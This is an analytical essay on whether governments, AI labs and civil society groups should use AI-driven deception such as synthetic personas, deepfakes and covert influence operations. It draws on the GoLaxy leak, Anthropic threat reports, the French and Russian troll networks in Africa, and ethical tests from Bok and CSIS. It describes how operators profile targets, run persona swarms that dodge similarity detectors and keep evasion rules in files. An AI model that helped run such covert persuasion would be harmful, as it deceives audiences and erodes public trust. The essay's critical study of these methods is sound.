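# Should Rule-Bound Actors Use the Deceptive AI Tools of Their Adversaries?

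## Who is bound by rules, and what counts as deception

Governments have long tried to shape opinion at home and abroad, sometimes in their own name and sometimes through front organisations, planted stories and forged letters. An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to change what an audience believes or does, often with the sponsor hidden. Since the early 2020s, the people who run these operations have been able to use generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request. Democratic governments, AI companies and civil society groups have to respond to these operations, and all three accept limits on how far they may deceive. Whether they should ever use the same methods depends partly on ethics, and also on whether the methods work and what happens if their use is discovered.

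A leak in 2025 showed an adversary's methods in unusual detail. That April, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of Mandarin PDFs, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. They were internal files of GoLaxy, a Beijing company that an institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded in 2010. Goldstein and the political scientist Brett Benson published their findings that August in a New York Times essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released the files on 8 September.

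The system described in the files collects social media posts and uses them to profile a person's values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and weak points. A language model then writes material to fit the profile. A synthetic persona, an invented person whose profile, face or messages come from AI, delivers the material, liking posts, leaving comments and adjusting its tone as the target responds. Goldstein and Benson read the files as showing that GoLaxy picked out thousands of participants and opinion leaders from 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter accounts and sent fake profiles to "correct" them, in order to blunt opposition to the 2020 national security law. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, GoLaxy recommended using bot networks to exploit divisions between the island's parties. It also held profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress.

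These files are good evidence of what GoLaxy built and offered, but weaker evidence of what it did. They contain no example of a persona's conversation. GoLaxy denied having a bot network or psychological profiling tools, though Goldstein and Benson saw pages about its government relationships disappear from its website after the Times asked for comment. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, places the firm in a crowded Chinese market for monitoring and steering public opinion. That market grew after a 2016 directive made government units at every level accountable for online controversies. She found that fully autonomous systems were still largely in testing and that most products depended on human operators.

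GoLaxy's managers have to satisfy their clients, whereas an official in a democratic defence ministry considering a similar proposal has to ask whether the law allows the purchase, who would review it, and what citizens and allies would think if they read about it. Such proposals exist. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) reported on a technology wish list from US Special Operations Command, which sought AI agents "to increase the scale of influence operations" and hoped to "suppress dissenting arguments" among foreign audiences. A spokesperson replied that the command requires human oversight of its AI and does not target the American public. A year later, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reported a Special Operations leader's warning about others using the same class of technology.

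A rule-bound actor is a government, lab or civil society group that must limit its use of deception because of law, published policy or its own public commitments. Governments are constrained mainly by law. American law and Pentagon policy generally prohibit military propaganda aimed at US audiences but largely don't protect foreigners, and the European Union's AI Act requires disclosure for some synthetic content. AI labs publish usage policies that mainly bind their customers, but a lab that ran fake personas would be doing what it bans others for. Civil society groups are constrained by their own promises. For example, fact-checkers who sign the International Fact-Checking Network's code agree to disclose who funds them.

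Actors bound by rules can still behave badly. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, August 2026) describes how marketers hired by Israel's government invented an American think tank, which they called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The institute published more than 100 reports without bylines in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants.

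### Four different acts

The Hanover Institute is an example of source deception, which means hiding or faking who is speaking, whether or not the message is true. Even if every report on its site had been accurate, readers would still have been misled, because they would have mistaken a government's contractor for an independent American institute.

Content deception is spreading a message the sender knows to be false, including forged images, audio and video. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked and probably AI-generated video falsely accused the Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its false claims, as Jessica Brandt reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Operators often combine false content with a false source, but either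 can occur without the other. A minister who lies at a press conference, for example, commits content deception under a real name.

Open messaging is persuasion under the sender's real name, with or without AI. It can be aggressive, one-sided and automated without deceiving anyone. Much of it is counter-messaging, which tries to weaken an opponent's propaganda or recruitment by answering it. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) proposes using defensive AI agents for this. The agents would step in only where someone has detected manipulation, clearly watermark everything they write and work under human supervision. They would also post sparingly, because even honest synthetic text could drown out human voices if there were too much of it.

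The last act is setting up a honeypot, a technique from computer security. A honeypot is a decoy system, account or service meant to make attackers waste effort or reveal themselves. A ministry might run a fake mail server full of invented correspondence. No employee or citizen has any reason to log in, so anyone who does is almost certainly an intruder, and the security team can watch what the intruder tries.

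| Act | Who is deceived | About what | Does it survive being announced as policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open messaging | Nobody | Nothing | Yes; disclosure is part of the method |
| Source deception | The audience | Who is speaking, and how many speakers there are | Poorly; a single persona may go unnoticed, but every unfamiliar voice becomes suspect |
| Content deception | The audience, and anyone who repeats the message | What happened | No; the announcement gives people a reason to doubt the sender's true statements too |
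| Honeypot | The intruder | Whether the system is real | Yes; attackers still cannot tell which machines are decoys |

The last column combines two questions. The first is whether the trick would still work if the policy were public. The second is whether the sender could openly defend the policy to the people it affects, which philosophers call the publicity test. A honeypot does well on both. A ministry can announce that some of its servers are fake and lose very little, and the announcement may even deter a few attackers.

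Labels are a poor guide to which act someone is proposing. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, describes how the company closed the account behind a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics. An Istanbul technology company sold access to the platform as a defensive tool against disinformation. The platform included about a thousand fake accounts on X, invented dossiers on an opposition politician, and a sham news site that republished Russian and Chinese state media with the attribution removed. The operator had pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that it succeeded. An official who bought the platform as advertised would have acquired tools for both source deception and content deception.

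### What AI changes

None of these acts is new, but AI changes how much work they take and how many people they need. The change is clearest in running a fake persona. Someone once had to invent the persona's biography, write in its voice and remember what it had already said. Goldstein told The Record that a decade ago he would sort people into clusters using 10 or 20 variables, which was considered good targeting. A language model can write for a single person, and a stored file can keep a record of what the persona has said. Anthropic found operators keeping doctrine, banned words and evasion rules in such files and reusing them across hundreds of sessions.

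In January 2023, researchers from OpenAI, Georgetown University and the Stanford Internet Observatory forecast much of this. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* lists a rise in the number of actors and more outsourcing among their predictions. Those two predictions have held up well. C. Shawn Eib of the detection firm Alethea told Axios, in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, that cheaper entry now lets many more firms sell these services, and two of the operations in Anthropic's report were run from ordinary commercial companies.

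Deceptive operations have also grown in scale. Schroeder and colleagues describe "swarms" in which one operator runs thousands of personas, each with its own slang and posting rhythm, so that detectors looking for similar accounts don't find them. The swarm runs around the clock, testing variants of a message and spreading the ones that draw a response. Their paper mostly warns of an imminent development, and the cases since then have been cruder. One French advertising agency used Claude, Anthropic's model, to fill about 70 fake news sites, with 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 fake commenters. The operation was detected partly because it published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anthropic rated it Category Two on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts.

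That agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, which would once have taken a large staff of translators. Ohlberg says AI matters most to Chinese firms for language, because few people have the foreign-language skills for this work. Readers could also once spot foreign accounts by their clumsy phrasing, but they can no longer count on that.

Unlike botnets, which repeat messages, AI personas can sustain a conversation, and this change bears most directly on the ethics. In one operation described in Anthropic's report, the actors cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. Experiments suggest why this appeals to them. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites one with 2,190 people in which a three-turn exchange with an AI system lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage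 points, and the effect was still present two months later. In another it cites, with 8,221 people, AI-written propaganda moved opinion by 21.2 points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda.

Bengio and colleagues note that distributing text often costs more than generating it, and that evidence of widespread or unusually effective manipulation outside the laboratory was limited as of February 2026. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said in Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) that it "remains unclear" whether AI increases the impact of influence operations. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026) still treated the effect on public opinion as an open question.

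The official with the proposal could get most of these gains without lying. A government can use AI to write in 20 languages, test its messages and talk with people at any hour, all under its own name. But it cannot openly appear to be many independent people. Schroeder and colleagues list "synthetic consensus" first among the harms because people take cues from what others seem to think. A thousand accounts have that influence only while readers believe a thousand people are behind them. So the case for source deception has to rest on the value of faking independent voices, or on reaching people who would refuse to listen to the real sender.

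### Credibility and legitimacy

Opponents of deception usually say it reduces trust, which can mean either credibility or legitimacy. Credibility is an audience's readiness to believe what an actor says. Legitimacy is the belief that an actor is entitled to its power and uses it according to acceptable rules.

In Britain after the Iraq war, the government's credibility fell while its legitimacy largely held. In September 2002 the government published a dossier asserting that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and after the invasion inspectors found no stockpiles. The dossier overstated its evidence, though the official inquiry did not conclude that ministers knowingly lied. The damage lasted anyway. When David Cameron asked Parliament to back action in Syria in 2013, he conceded that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and he lost the vote. Yet the government that issued the dossier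 had won re-election in 2005, and even its angriest critics mostly continued to treat it as the lawful government. Conversely, civilians under occupation may believe every warning the occupying army broadcasts, because the warnings have always been accurate, and still deny that the army has any right to be there.

Scholars disagree about what legitimacy consists of, which matters for secret programmes. The sociologist Mark Suchman, in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), defined it as a generalised perception that an entity's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate within a shared system of norms. Because legitimacy is a perception, an organisation can break the norms and keep it as long as nobody notices. It can also survive a lapse that people dismiss as a one-off, because the perception is generalised. On this account, a fake persona damages an actor's legitimacy on exposure, when the public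 discovers that the actor was behind it.

David Beetham, a political theorist, rejected that way of thinking in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991). He argued that power is legitimate when it follows established rules, when beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify those rules, and when the ruled show their consent. A secret programme that breaks the rules fails the first condition even if nobody finds out. The psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), based on interviews with Chicago residents, found that people comply with the law largely because they regard the authorities as legitimate, and that this view depends heavily on whether they think the procedures were fair. Tyler studied police and courts, so applying the result to propaganda is an inference, but a reasonable one, because a person talking to a government's fake persona has had no fair procedure.

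Exposure and the spread of fakes do more harm to an actor that needs people to believe its evidence than to one that only needs them to doubt everything. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome being caught, because the revelation itself spreads confusion. Once fakes are common, a guilty party can also dismiss true evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

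### Where the disagreement lies

There are four positions on what the official should do. The first is that a rule-bound actor should never deceive the public, at home or abroad, and should answer propaganda only under its own name. The second allows rare exceptions for grave threats, each with its own approval and review. The third, which is more hawkish, would use the adversary's tools on foreign audiences while protecting citizens at home. *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary on AI agents in offensive information operations from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, falls in this group. The fourth permits deceiving attackers, with honeypots and similar decoys, but not audiences.

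People who hold these positions disagree on four questions. Does deception persuade people better than open messaging, and by enough to matter? How does exposure affect an actor's credibility and legitimacy, and for how long? Can limits on official deception hold once a government has the tools and a reason to use them? Do the reasons that bind governments also apply to AI labs and civil society groups, which are unelected and cannot compel anyone?

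## The case for never deceiving the public

Jessica Brandt (2021) defended the strictest of the four positions, a flat rule against deceiving any public, in *How Democracies Can Win an Information Contest Without Undercutting Their Values*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Her rule bans covert attempts to sway public debate with false or misleading information. It also bans deceptive practices such as invented online personas, even if they post only accurate news.

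Brandt argues that citizens can govern themselves only if the truth is knowable, they can tell it from falsehood, and they use it when they make decisions. An autocrat needs none of this. A democratic government that spreads fakes therefore does something worse than act hypocritically, because it weakens the ideas its own authority rests on.

Brandt argues that when citizens learn their government has been deceiving foreigners, they may also lose trust in what it tells them. She does not measure this loss, so its size is a question for research on what happens when deception is exposed. She worries more broadly that each discovered fake makes manipulation look universal.

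In her view, a democracy that answers with fake accounts is competing where its rival is strongest. Russia and China can exploit Western platforms without caring about the damage to the companies, while they control much of what their own citizens read. Their officials face almost no penalty for lying. Schneier on Security's *Information Attacks against Democracies* suggests that the two systems also respond differently to the same techniques. Fake news helps an autocracy by leaving everyone unsure about the political alternatives, but in a democracy it leads people to question the political systems they share. If that is right, two governments could run identical campaigns against each other and only the democracy would be hurt.

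Brandt concludes that this long-term harm outweighs any passing foreign policy gain. That judgement depends on how much the deception achieves. Her main example is one of the few operations linked to a democracy for which outsiders have published figures.

### Trolls against trolls in Central Africa

On 15 December 2020, Facebook removed a network of fake accounts aimed mainly at Mali and the Central African Republic. Its investigators linked the network to individuals associated with the French military. According to AP's *Facebook removes French, Russian accounts active in Africa*, this was the first time Facebook had acted against a network tied to people associated with a Western government. A month earlier, President Emmanuel Macron had accused Russia and Turkey of funding people who stirred up resentment of France in the African media, according to The Moscow Times (2020). Facebook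 did not attribute the network to the French state, and Graphika's analysis of the accounts, *More-Troll Kombat*, offers no evidence that French institutions ran it.

The Malian part began in May 2018. Its accounts posed as locals, praised Malian and French troops and mocked jihadists. The Central African part started in January 2019. On 30 October that year, Facebook exposed networks linked to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman behind the Wagner mercenary group and the Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" that had interfered in American politics. Within three weeks, the French operators had launched a video channel mocking Russian trolls and a Facebook group called "Anti fake news Centrafrique". The account that created the group used a photograph of Muhammad Ali, and two other accounts seem to have used AI-generated faces. From then on, the Central African accounts posted about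 little except Russian trolls. This supports Brandt's point about imitation, because Prigozhin's people had in effect set the French operators' agenda.

The operators had been using false names, and they also began posting false evidence. In October 2020, their accounts shared a photograph that supposedly showed 1,000 Russian mercenaries arriving secretly in Africa. It showed Russian military medics landing in Kyrgyzstan to help with Covid-19, and someone had flipped the image and changed its colours. Someone had also added the silhouette of an armed white man to a picture of gold miners in Congo. The accounts that posted these pictures claimed to be fighting disinformation.

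From January 2020, the Russian and French operators argued in the same Facebook groups and investigated each other's profile pictures, each calling the other a foreign troll "with complete accuracy and utter hypocrisy", in Graphika's words. In May, a Russian persona named Eric Humez published a long post accusing a French persona, Martin Kossipé, of trying to recruit him to write anti-Russian articles. Graphika could not establish whether that had happened. The Russians had plainly guessed who they were dealing with, but an ordinary reader in Bangui had no way of knowing that both men were invented.

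Gleicher and Agranovich (2020) published Facebook's counts for both networks in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from France and Russia*. Graphika broke down the audiences in more detail.

| | French network | Russian network in Central and Southern Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook accounts | 84 | 61 |
| Pages | 6 | 29 |
| Accounts following the pages | About 4,700 | About 263,000 |
| Accounts in the groups | About 1,400 | About 29,000 |
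| Largest page or group about the Central African Republic | 34 members | Over 50,000 followers |
| Advertising | None reported | About $38,000 |

Follower counts are easy to inflate, so the Russian figures may overstate the Russian operation's reach. The French figures are strong evidence of failure. A single page about Mali had almost all of the French followers. Most of the anti-Russian videos on YouTube had fewer than 100 views, and the most popular had 151. Graphika found that few people outside the two operations engaged with the French accounts.

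These numbers support Brandt's argument about the gains but weaken her argument about the harm. She writes that the operation "crowded out the authentic public discourse" in Africa, but a group of 34 members cannot have crowded out much. The better-documented harm is that both sides accused uninvolved people of being trolls. The Russians, for example, spread a fake confession to discredit Corbeau News, a local publication critical of Moscow. A stranger could also present fake proof that someone arguing honestly in those groups was a foreign agent.

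In September 2018, four months after the first accounts appeared, research units of the French foreign and armed forces ministries published a joint report on information manipulation that contained good advice. It recommended that governments limit their own role and let journalists and civil society lead. It also warned that clandestine operations against manipulators, if exposed, "can jeopardize the very credibility of the source" and strengthen the people they were meant to undermine.

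### What deception does to the institution that runs it

That warning, like much of Brandt's argument, depends on someone finding out, but the historian Thomas Rid's argument does not. In *What Is Disinformation?*, the introduction to his book *Active Measures* (2020), Rid argues that disinformation erodes the foundations of an open society in the perpetrator's country as well as the victim's. When large, secretive bureaucracies deceive systematically over a long time, they adapt their culture to the work and undermine the legitimacy of public administration at home. A country, he writes, cannot "excel at disinformation and at democracy at the same time".

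Rid is writing about organisations, and his best evidence comes from Ladislav Bittman, a Czechoslovak disinformation officer who defected in 1968. Bittman described how Eastern bloc states built whole departments in the 1960s to bend facts, with procedures for proposing, authorising and evaluating each project. He put the number of Cold War operations at more than ten thousand. An office like that needs skilled forgers, managers who reward them for forgery, and a habit of hiding its work from auditors, legislators and other departments. Those skills and habits remain when a project ends, and a minister facing a domestic embarrassment can call on them.

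American history gives the theory little support. Rid thinks West and East were morally and operationally equivalent for only one decade, after the Second World War, when the CIA was at least as good at disinformation as the Soviets. He says American intelligence gave it up almost completely after the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. In *War by Other Means*, a review in The American Scholar, James Gibney calls that claim too categorical, though he accepts that public unease and congressional oversight brought more restraint. If Rid is right about the withdrawal, the United States did not deceive for long enough to show the damage he predicts, and if Gibney's doubt is justified, American democracy survived more deception than Rid allows. Rid's mechanism is still plausible, but the evidence for it comes more from how disinformation offices work than from any democracy they have brought down.

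### Bok and the publicity test

The ethical argument against deception applies even if the deception is never exposed and does not weaken the institution that practices it. Its classic source is *Lying* (1978) by the philosopher Sissela Bok, who defined a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive someone. By that definition, the claim "born in Bamako" in a synthetic persona's profile is a lie, even if the persona's later posts are accurate. Rid describes an older case in which the KGB published true content under a false name. Its 1960 pamphlet recounted real lynchings of Black Americans and reached more than a dozen African countries as the work of a fake African American activist group.

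Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, restates Bok's argument for honesty in two steps. First, if nobody could count on being told the truth, you would have to check everything yourself, and you could not even learn how to check, because education means taking other people's word for things. Everyone therefore gains from a general practice of honesty, including liars, since lies work only on people who expect the truth. But liars leave the work of keeping up the practice to others. The second step is that fairness requires me to be as honest as I rely on everyone else to be, unless I can explain why I am special.

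This gives a strong presumption against lying, though Bok thinks some lies can overcome it. She proposes the publicity test to identify them. The would-be liar asks whether a truthful alternative exists, what relationship they have with the person they would deceive, what good and harm would follow, and how the lie would affect honesty in general. Then they put their reasoning to other people, including some who do not share their loyalties. They need to consult others because liars are poor judges of their own lies and easily find reasons that the people they deceive almost never accept.

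In her chapter on enemies in *Lying*, Bok accepts that deceit may be defensible where force would be, above all in open hostilities, when each side knows what to expect of the other. But lies meant for an enemy usually reach other people too, and people are quick to decide who their enemies are. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, Washington announced that a weather aircraft had strayed off course. The Soviets were already holding the pilot, so the story mostly fooled Americans and their allies.

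In Bill Moyers's television interview *Sissela Bok* (1988), Bok discussed lies to foreigners and the case of Oliver North, the White House aide who became a hero to many Americans after admitting that he had deceived Congress in the Iran-contra affair. Bok thought many of North's admirers did not care whether he lied to foreigners, particularly Iranians. She asked them to imagine themselves in the place of the people he deceived, and warned that those who lie for them today may need to lie to them next time.

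Suppose a defence ministry wants to use AI to run a fictitious fact-checker in Bangui. The persona will post only true corrections of Russian rumours, and the ministry believes that nobody there will listen to its embassy. The officials first consider truthful alternatives, such as publishing their evidence under their own name, passing it to local reporters who can check it, or asking the platform to investigate. These may reach fewer people, but the French network reached hardly anyone. The persona would also deceive Central African citizens, who have done nothing to the ministry, while the Russian operators may well see through it. Some readers may drop a false belief, but if the persona were exposed, it would confirm the Russian story that foreigners manipulate the country and cast suspicion on every genuine fact-checker there.

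Then the officials have to consult other people. A colleague in the ministry will probably approve, but a Central African journalist, whose profession the persona imitates, almost certainly won't. Voters at home might be content until asked how they would feel about a foreign army running fake fact-checkers in their own capital. The plan fails even though every post would have been true.

The result depends on whom the officials count as the public. If only their own voters count, the plan could pass, which is why Bok's point about foreigners matters so much. Secrecy is also an obstacle, because an official with a classified proposal cannot put it to people of all allegiances and has to imagine their answers while wanting the project to go ahead.

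A flat ban on deceiving the public is stricter than Bok's test, which allows some lies. A defender of the ban can reply that Bok's reasoning recommends it for governments, because officials judge their own cases badly, can seldom consult others, and with AI can affect thousands of people through one mistaken approval. The ban may sometimes give the wrong answer and still do better than officials deciding case by case.

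### Fighting openly

Ukraine has shown how a government can use a synthetic figure without deceiving the public. In May 2024, its foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi, a computer-generated spokeswoman who reads consular announcements on video. The ministry announced from the start that she was synthetic and said that people write and check her statements. It modelled her on a singer, with the singer's consent. Each video carries a code linking to the text on the ministry's website, so that viewers can spot imitations. Shi passes the publicity test because the ministry hides nothing about her from viewers. She helps the ministry publish announcements quickly and gives it a recognisable face, but she cannot win over people who refuse to listen to it.

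Brandt wants democracies to campaign as persistently as their rivals do, but truthfully. She borrows the idea of "persistent engagement" from American cyber strategy, in which military teams stay in constant contact with opponents instead of waiting for an attack. Applied to information, this means continuous campaigns about the corruption, repression and broken promises of autocratic governments, aimed at people who live under them and at countries where democracy is weak. In Africa, she argues, France could have exposed the Russian network and helped the affected governments and civil society groups resist it. She also wants democracies to invest in local and independent media, because autocrats are more vulnerable to open information than democracies are.

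Brandt also proposes measures that don't rely on persuasion. Governments could target the money that Kremlin associates keep in Western banks. They could also use cyber operations against the people who run the campaigns. US Cyber Command reportedly did this before the 2018 midterm elections, when it took the Internet Research Agency offline for a time. An attack on a troll farm's servers deceives no audience, so it is consistent with the rule, as are honeypots. She admits that success is far from guaranteed. Sanctions deter only if Moscow and Beijing believe the sanctions would end once the manipulation stopped, and people who profit from financial secrecy will resist reform.

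In the Central African Republic, exposure worked but had to be repeated. In October 2019, Facebook publicly removed most of the Russian accounts that focused on the country, which the French fake accounts never came close to doing. By the following March, the Russians had built more than 40 new accounts and pages.

### Three objections

Democracies have often deceived, so critics of the rule may think no government has ever met its standard. Gibney writes that CIA-funded groups in 1950s Berlin sent out 15,000 leaflet balloons a month, forged orders to sabotage East German factories and published convincing imitations of East German magazines. Brandt herself cites the false account of the Gulf of Tonkin incident, which helped escalate the Vietnam War. She replies that reforms in the 1970s made official deception rarer, though she calls the restraints incomplete and fragile.

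Later history challenges that reply. John Mearsheimer's *Why Leaders Lie* (2011) counts four major lies by the Bush administration before the Iraq War, including the claim to be completely certain that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. According to *The Bodyguard of Lies*, a review in The New Rambler, Mearsheimer suspects that democratic leaders are more likely than autocrats to lie to their own citizens about controversial policies, because they have to win elections. He offers this as a hypothesis for others to test. If it is true, Brandt's picture of democracies as comparatively honest needs correcting, but her rule becomes more urgent, since leaders with that incentive especially should not have a ready-made apparatus for deception. Past lies show that the rule is hard to keep, but not that keeping it would be a mistake.

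A second complaint is that the truth is too slow. Brandt concedes that debunking works only partly and says it can even entrench false beliefs, but the evidence for entrenchment is weak. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), by the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. Deception isn't quick either, since a new persona starts with no followers. The French anti-fake-news group had 34 after a year.

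Governments can also warn the public about a lie before an adversary tells it. In February 2022, American officials announced that Russia was preparing a staged video as a pretext for invading Ukraine. Russia invaded anyway, but it had to justify the invasion to audiences who had already heard the warning. The episode also showed that past falsehoods make a government harder to believe. When the State Department's spokesman presented the claim without supporting evidence, a veteran Associated Press reporter pressed him for proof and brought up the weapons that were never found in Iraq.

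Responding hastily can also do harm. Rid argues that overreaction is among the most insidious dangers of disinformation, and Gibney cites a case from Rid's book in which a front-page New York Times story gave a crude, obscure Russian advertisement an audience it had never had. The objection still holds in one narrow case. Openness has no good answer to a rumour that will get people killed within hours when it spreads among people who refuse to believe the government whatever it says.

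The last objection is that the argument rules out too much. Undercover officers lie about who they are, and interrogators lie about evidence. If deceiving the public is always wrong, these lies may seem wrong too.

Luke William Hunt, a philosopher and former FBI agent, argues in *The Police Can Lie to You* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that serious police deception resembles fraud. In 1989, detectives investigating the rape of a jogger in New York's Central Park told teenage suspects that the others had implicated them, and falsely told one that his fingerprints were on the victim's clothing. Five boys confessed and went to prison, while the real attacker remained free. Hunt would allow deception this serious only in emergencies such as a kidnapping, and would have legislators limit or remove police power to lie to minors. Slobogin, in *Lying and Confessing* (2007), is more permissive. He would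 allow deceit in interrogations only between arrest and formal charge, after honest methods have failed, without coercion, and never against vulnerable suspects.

A fake persona addressing a city could not meet conditions like these. The police deceive a particular person they have reason to suspect. Everyone knows that they sometimes do this, legislators can debate it, and a defendant can challenge it in court. An influence operation deceives readers who are not suspected of anything and will never get a hearing to challenge it.

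This reply works, but it leaves the strict position open to an objection. If police deception is acceptable because it has public rules, a specific target and later review, an advocate of rare exceptions can ask why an influence operation with all three should be forbidden. A defender of the strict position can answer that an audience is never a specific target in the way a suspect is, because messages spread to people nobody chose. Hunt's kidnapping case makes that answer harder to accept. He would let the police commit what amounts to fraud to find a missing child, and a rumour about to set off a massacre threatens many more lives.

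## The case for rare exceptions, approved one by one

For their CSIS report *Government Use of Deepfakes* (2024), Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian gave six people with experience of AI and national defence a scenario in which a democratic government could use deepfakes, realistic fake recordings produced with AI, to try to stop an imminent massacre. The six included retired generals from the United States and Asia, a former head of a US intelligence agency and a former White House lawyer. In the scenario, a dictator plans to wipe out a minority that makes up about 15 percent of the population, and his intelligence chief is secretly willing to overthrow him. A Western agency has made deepfakes in which the dictator boasts of robbing the treasury and calls most of the majority group stupid. Releasing them might reduce his support enough for the coup to succeed.

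One of the six interviewees opposed deepfakes under almost any circumstances. The others would not rule them out in advance but wanted tight limits and senior approval. The authors, a terrorism scholar, a law lecturer and a computer scientist, take a similar view. They start from a presumption against deepfakes, because people who catch a government lying may doubt its true statements for years. A few emergencies might justify exceptions, which officials should identify by asking the same questions every time. Six interviews are weak evidence of what officials in general would decide. Several of the interviewees also came from institutions that might want the tool, so their reservations are stronger evidence than their willingness.

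### Seven questions

| Factor | What officials have to ask | An example from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Will the fake achieve its purpose, and could an honest method do it instead? | A dictator calls the video a foreign forgery and rallies nationalists behind him |
| Audience | Who will see it, and can it be kept from everyone else? | Subtitles bring a foreign-language fake home |
| Harms | Could innocent people suffer? | Protesters rise up against the leader and his troops shoot them |
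| Law | Does international law allow it? | Propaganda about a foreign election is usually lawful if it does not coerce |
| Target | Whom does the fake depict, and is that person alive? | A fake of a president needs the highest level of approval |
| Goal | Does it protect people from immediate harm, or serve something less? | Propping up a billionaire's share price is not a good enough reason |
| Traceability | Could anyone trace it to the government, and what would follow? | Better detection software exposes an old fake |

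The questions have no weights or passing score, so two committees could answer them all the same way and still reach different decisions. The interviewees came close to fixed rules on some points. All of them said a government should never aim deepfakes at its own population, and they largely accepted three purposes: meeting an immediate threat, answering another government's deepfakes, and teaching the public how convincing fakes can be.

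The second purpose is the weakest. One executive proposed never using deepfakes first, but flooding the internet with them if an adversary did. The authors worry that this would make the internet worse for billions of people who have no part in the quarrel. Byman had rejected the idea in an earlier Brookings Institution paper, *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023). It concluded, much as Brandt does, that answering propaganda in kind hurts democracies more. The same paper ruled out using deepfakes to divide allies, polarise societies or undermine popular support for an opponent.

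A retired general from outside the United States thought a fake could also be justified if it showed the truth about a real atrocity that had left no footage. Some interviewees accepted a made-up image of a burial pit on those terms. But the government might get the details wrong, and if someone exposed the image as fake, people might conclude that the real pits did not exist either. Labelling the image as a reconstruction avoids most of this risk and makes it open messaging, which needs no exception.

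### The disloyal general

*Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* (Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian, 2024) and the CSIS report between them discuss a much smaller operation several times. In the first, a planted video shows a Russian general voicing disloyalty to Vladimir Putin before an invasion. In the second, a Western agency leaks a video to Putin alone, showing the foreign intelligence chief Sergey Naryshkin and General Valery Gerasimov discussing something treasonous. The papers discuss the idea in pieces, and applying all seven questions to it shows how their test works.

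The video works only if it reaches Putin through a source he trusts, he believes it, and he then puts off the invasion. Byman said in the podcast *How Should Governments Use Deepfakes?* (Lostri, Byman and colleagues, 2024) that planting it would take very precise intelligence. He and his colleagues doubt that even a successful fake order from a single general would change much strategically, and the same doubt applies to the video. A public warning, like the one Washington gave in February 2022, is an honest alternative. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point, judged in the Lieber Institute's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare* that the American warning made it harder for Russia to create a pretext.

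The proposal's main strength is its small audience. Ordinary Russians would never see the video, and Putin would want to keep it quiet, since no leader wants it known that his generals are plotting. The harms are harder to contain because, as Byman and colleagues point out, a handful of viewers can make decisions that affect millions. Putin might purge his officers or invade sooner. The innocent general could be imprisoned or killed. If the purge removed officers who had been urging caution, the fake would have made war more likely.

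The law is unclear. Outside armed conflict, the principle of non-intervention forbids states from coercively interfering in matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt defines an action as coercive if it is intended to make a state do something it otherwise would not, or to stop it doing something it otherwise would. A video meant to make Putin call off an invasion seems to fit that definition. But no state is entitled to invade its neighbour, so it is doubtful that the principle protects this decision.

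The target is a serving general, who matters less than a president but is alive, prominent and able to deny everything. The goal is a strong point in the video's favor, because an invasion threatens many lives at once. Of the seven considerations, traceability counts most against it. According to the paper, the public usually finds out in the end. Someone in the agency may leak the secret to get credit for fooling Putin or to win a bigger budget, and software that does not exist yet may identify the video as fake years later. After that, Moscow could dismiss any genuine recording of a Russian officer as another American fake.

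This proposal is attractive because its audience is tiny and its purpose is grave, but the decision depends on how Putin would react. If the analysts cannot say with some confidence that he would delay rather than speed up, the government would probably be giving up credibility later for an uncertain benefit now. A committee that answered the questions honestly would usually refuse.

A deepfake is easier to justify in a variant of the genocide scenario, where it misleads the regime's commanders into leaving an area unguarded so that the threatened people can escape. The commanders only have to believe it briefly, and if they see through it, the threatened people are probably little worse off than before.

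### The review committee

The idea of a standing procedure came from the Brookings paper, which called it a Deepfakes Equities Process and modelled it on how the US government handles newly discovered software flaws. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the software's maker can exploit it for spying or report it so that the maker can fix it. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process*, explain the procedure for software flaws using a document the government released in 2017. The agency that finds the flaw notifies a secretariat, usually run by the National Security Agency (NSA), which has one business day to alert contacts in ten agencies. Any of them can claim an interest in using the flaw. If they disagree, they try to reach a consensus, and if that fails they vote. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council, the president's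 forum for security policy.
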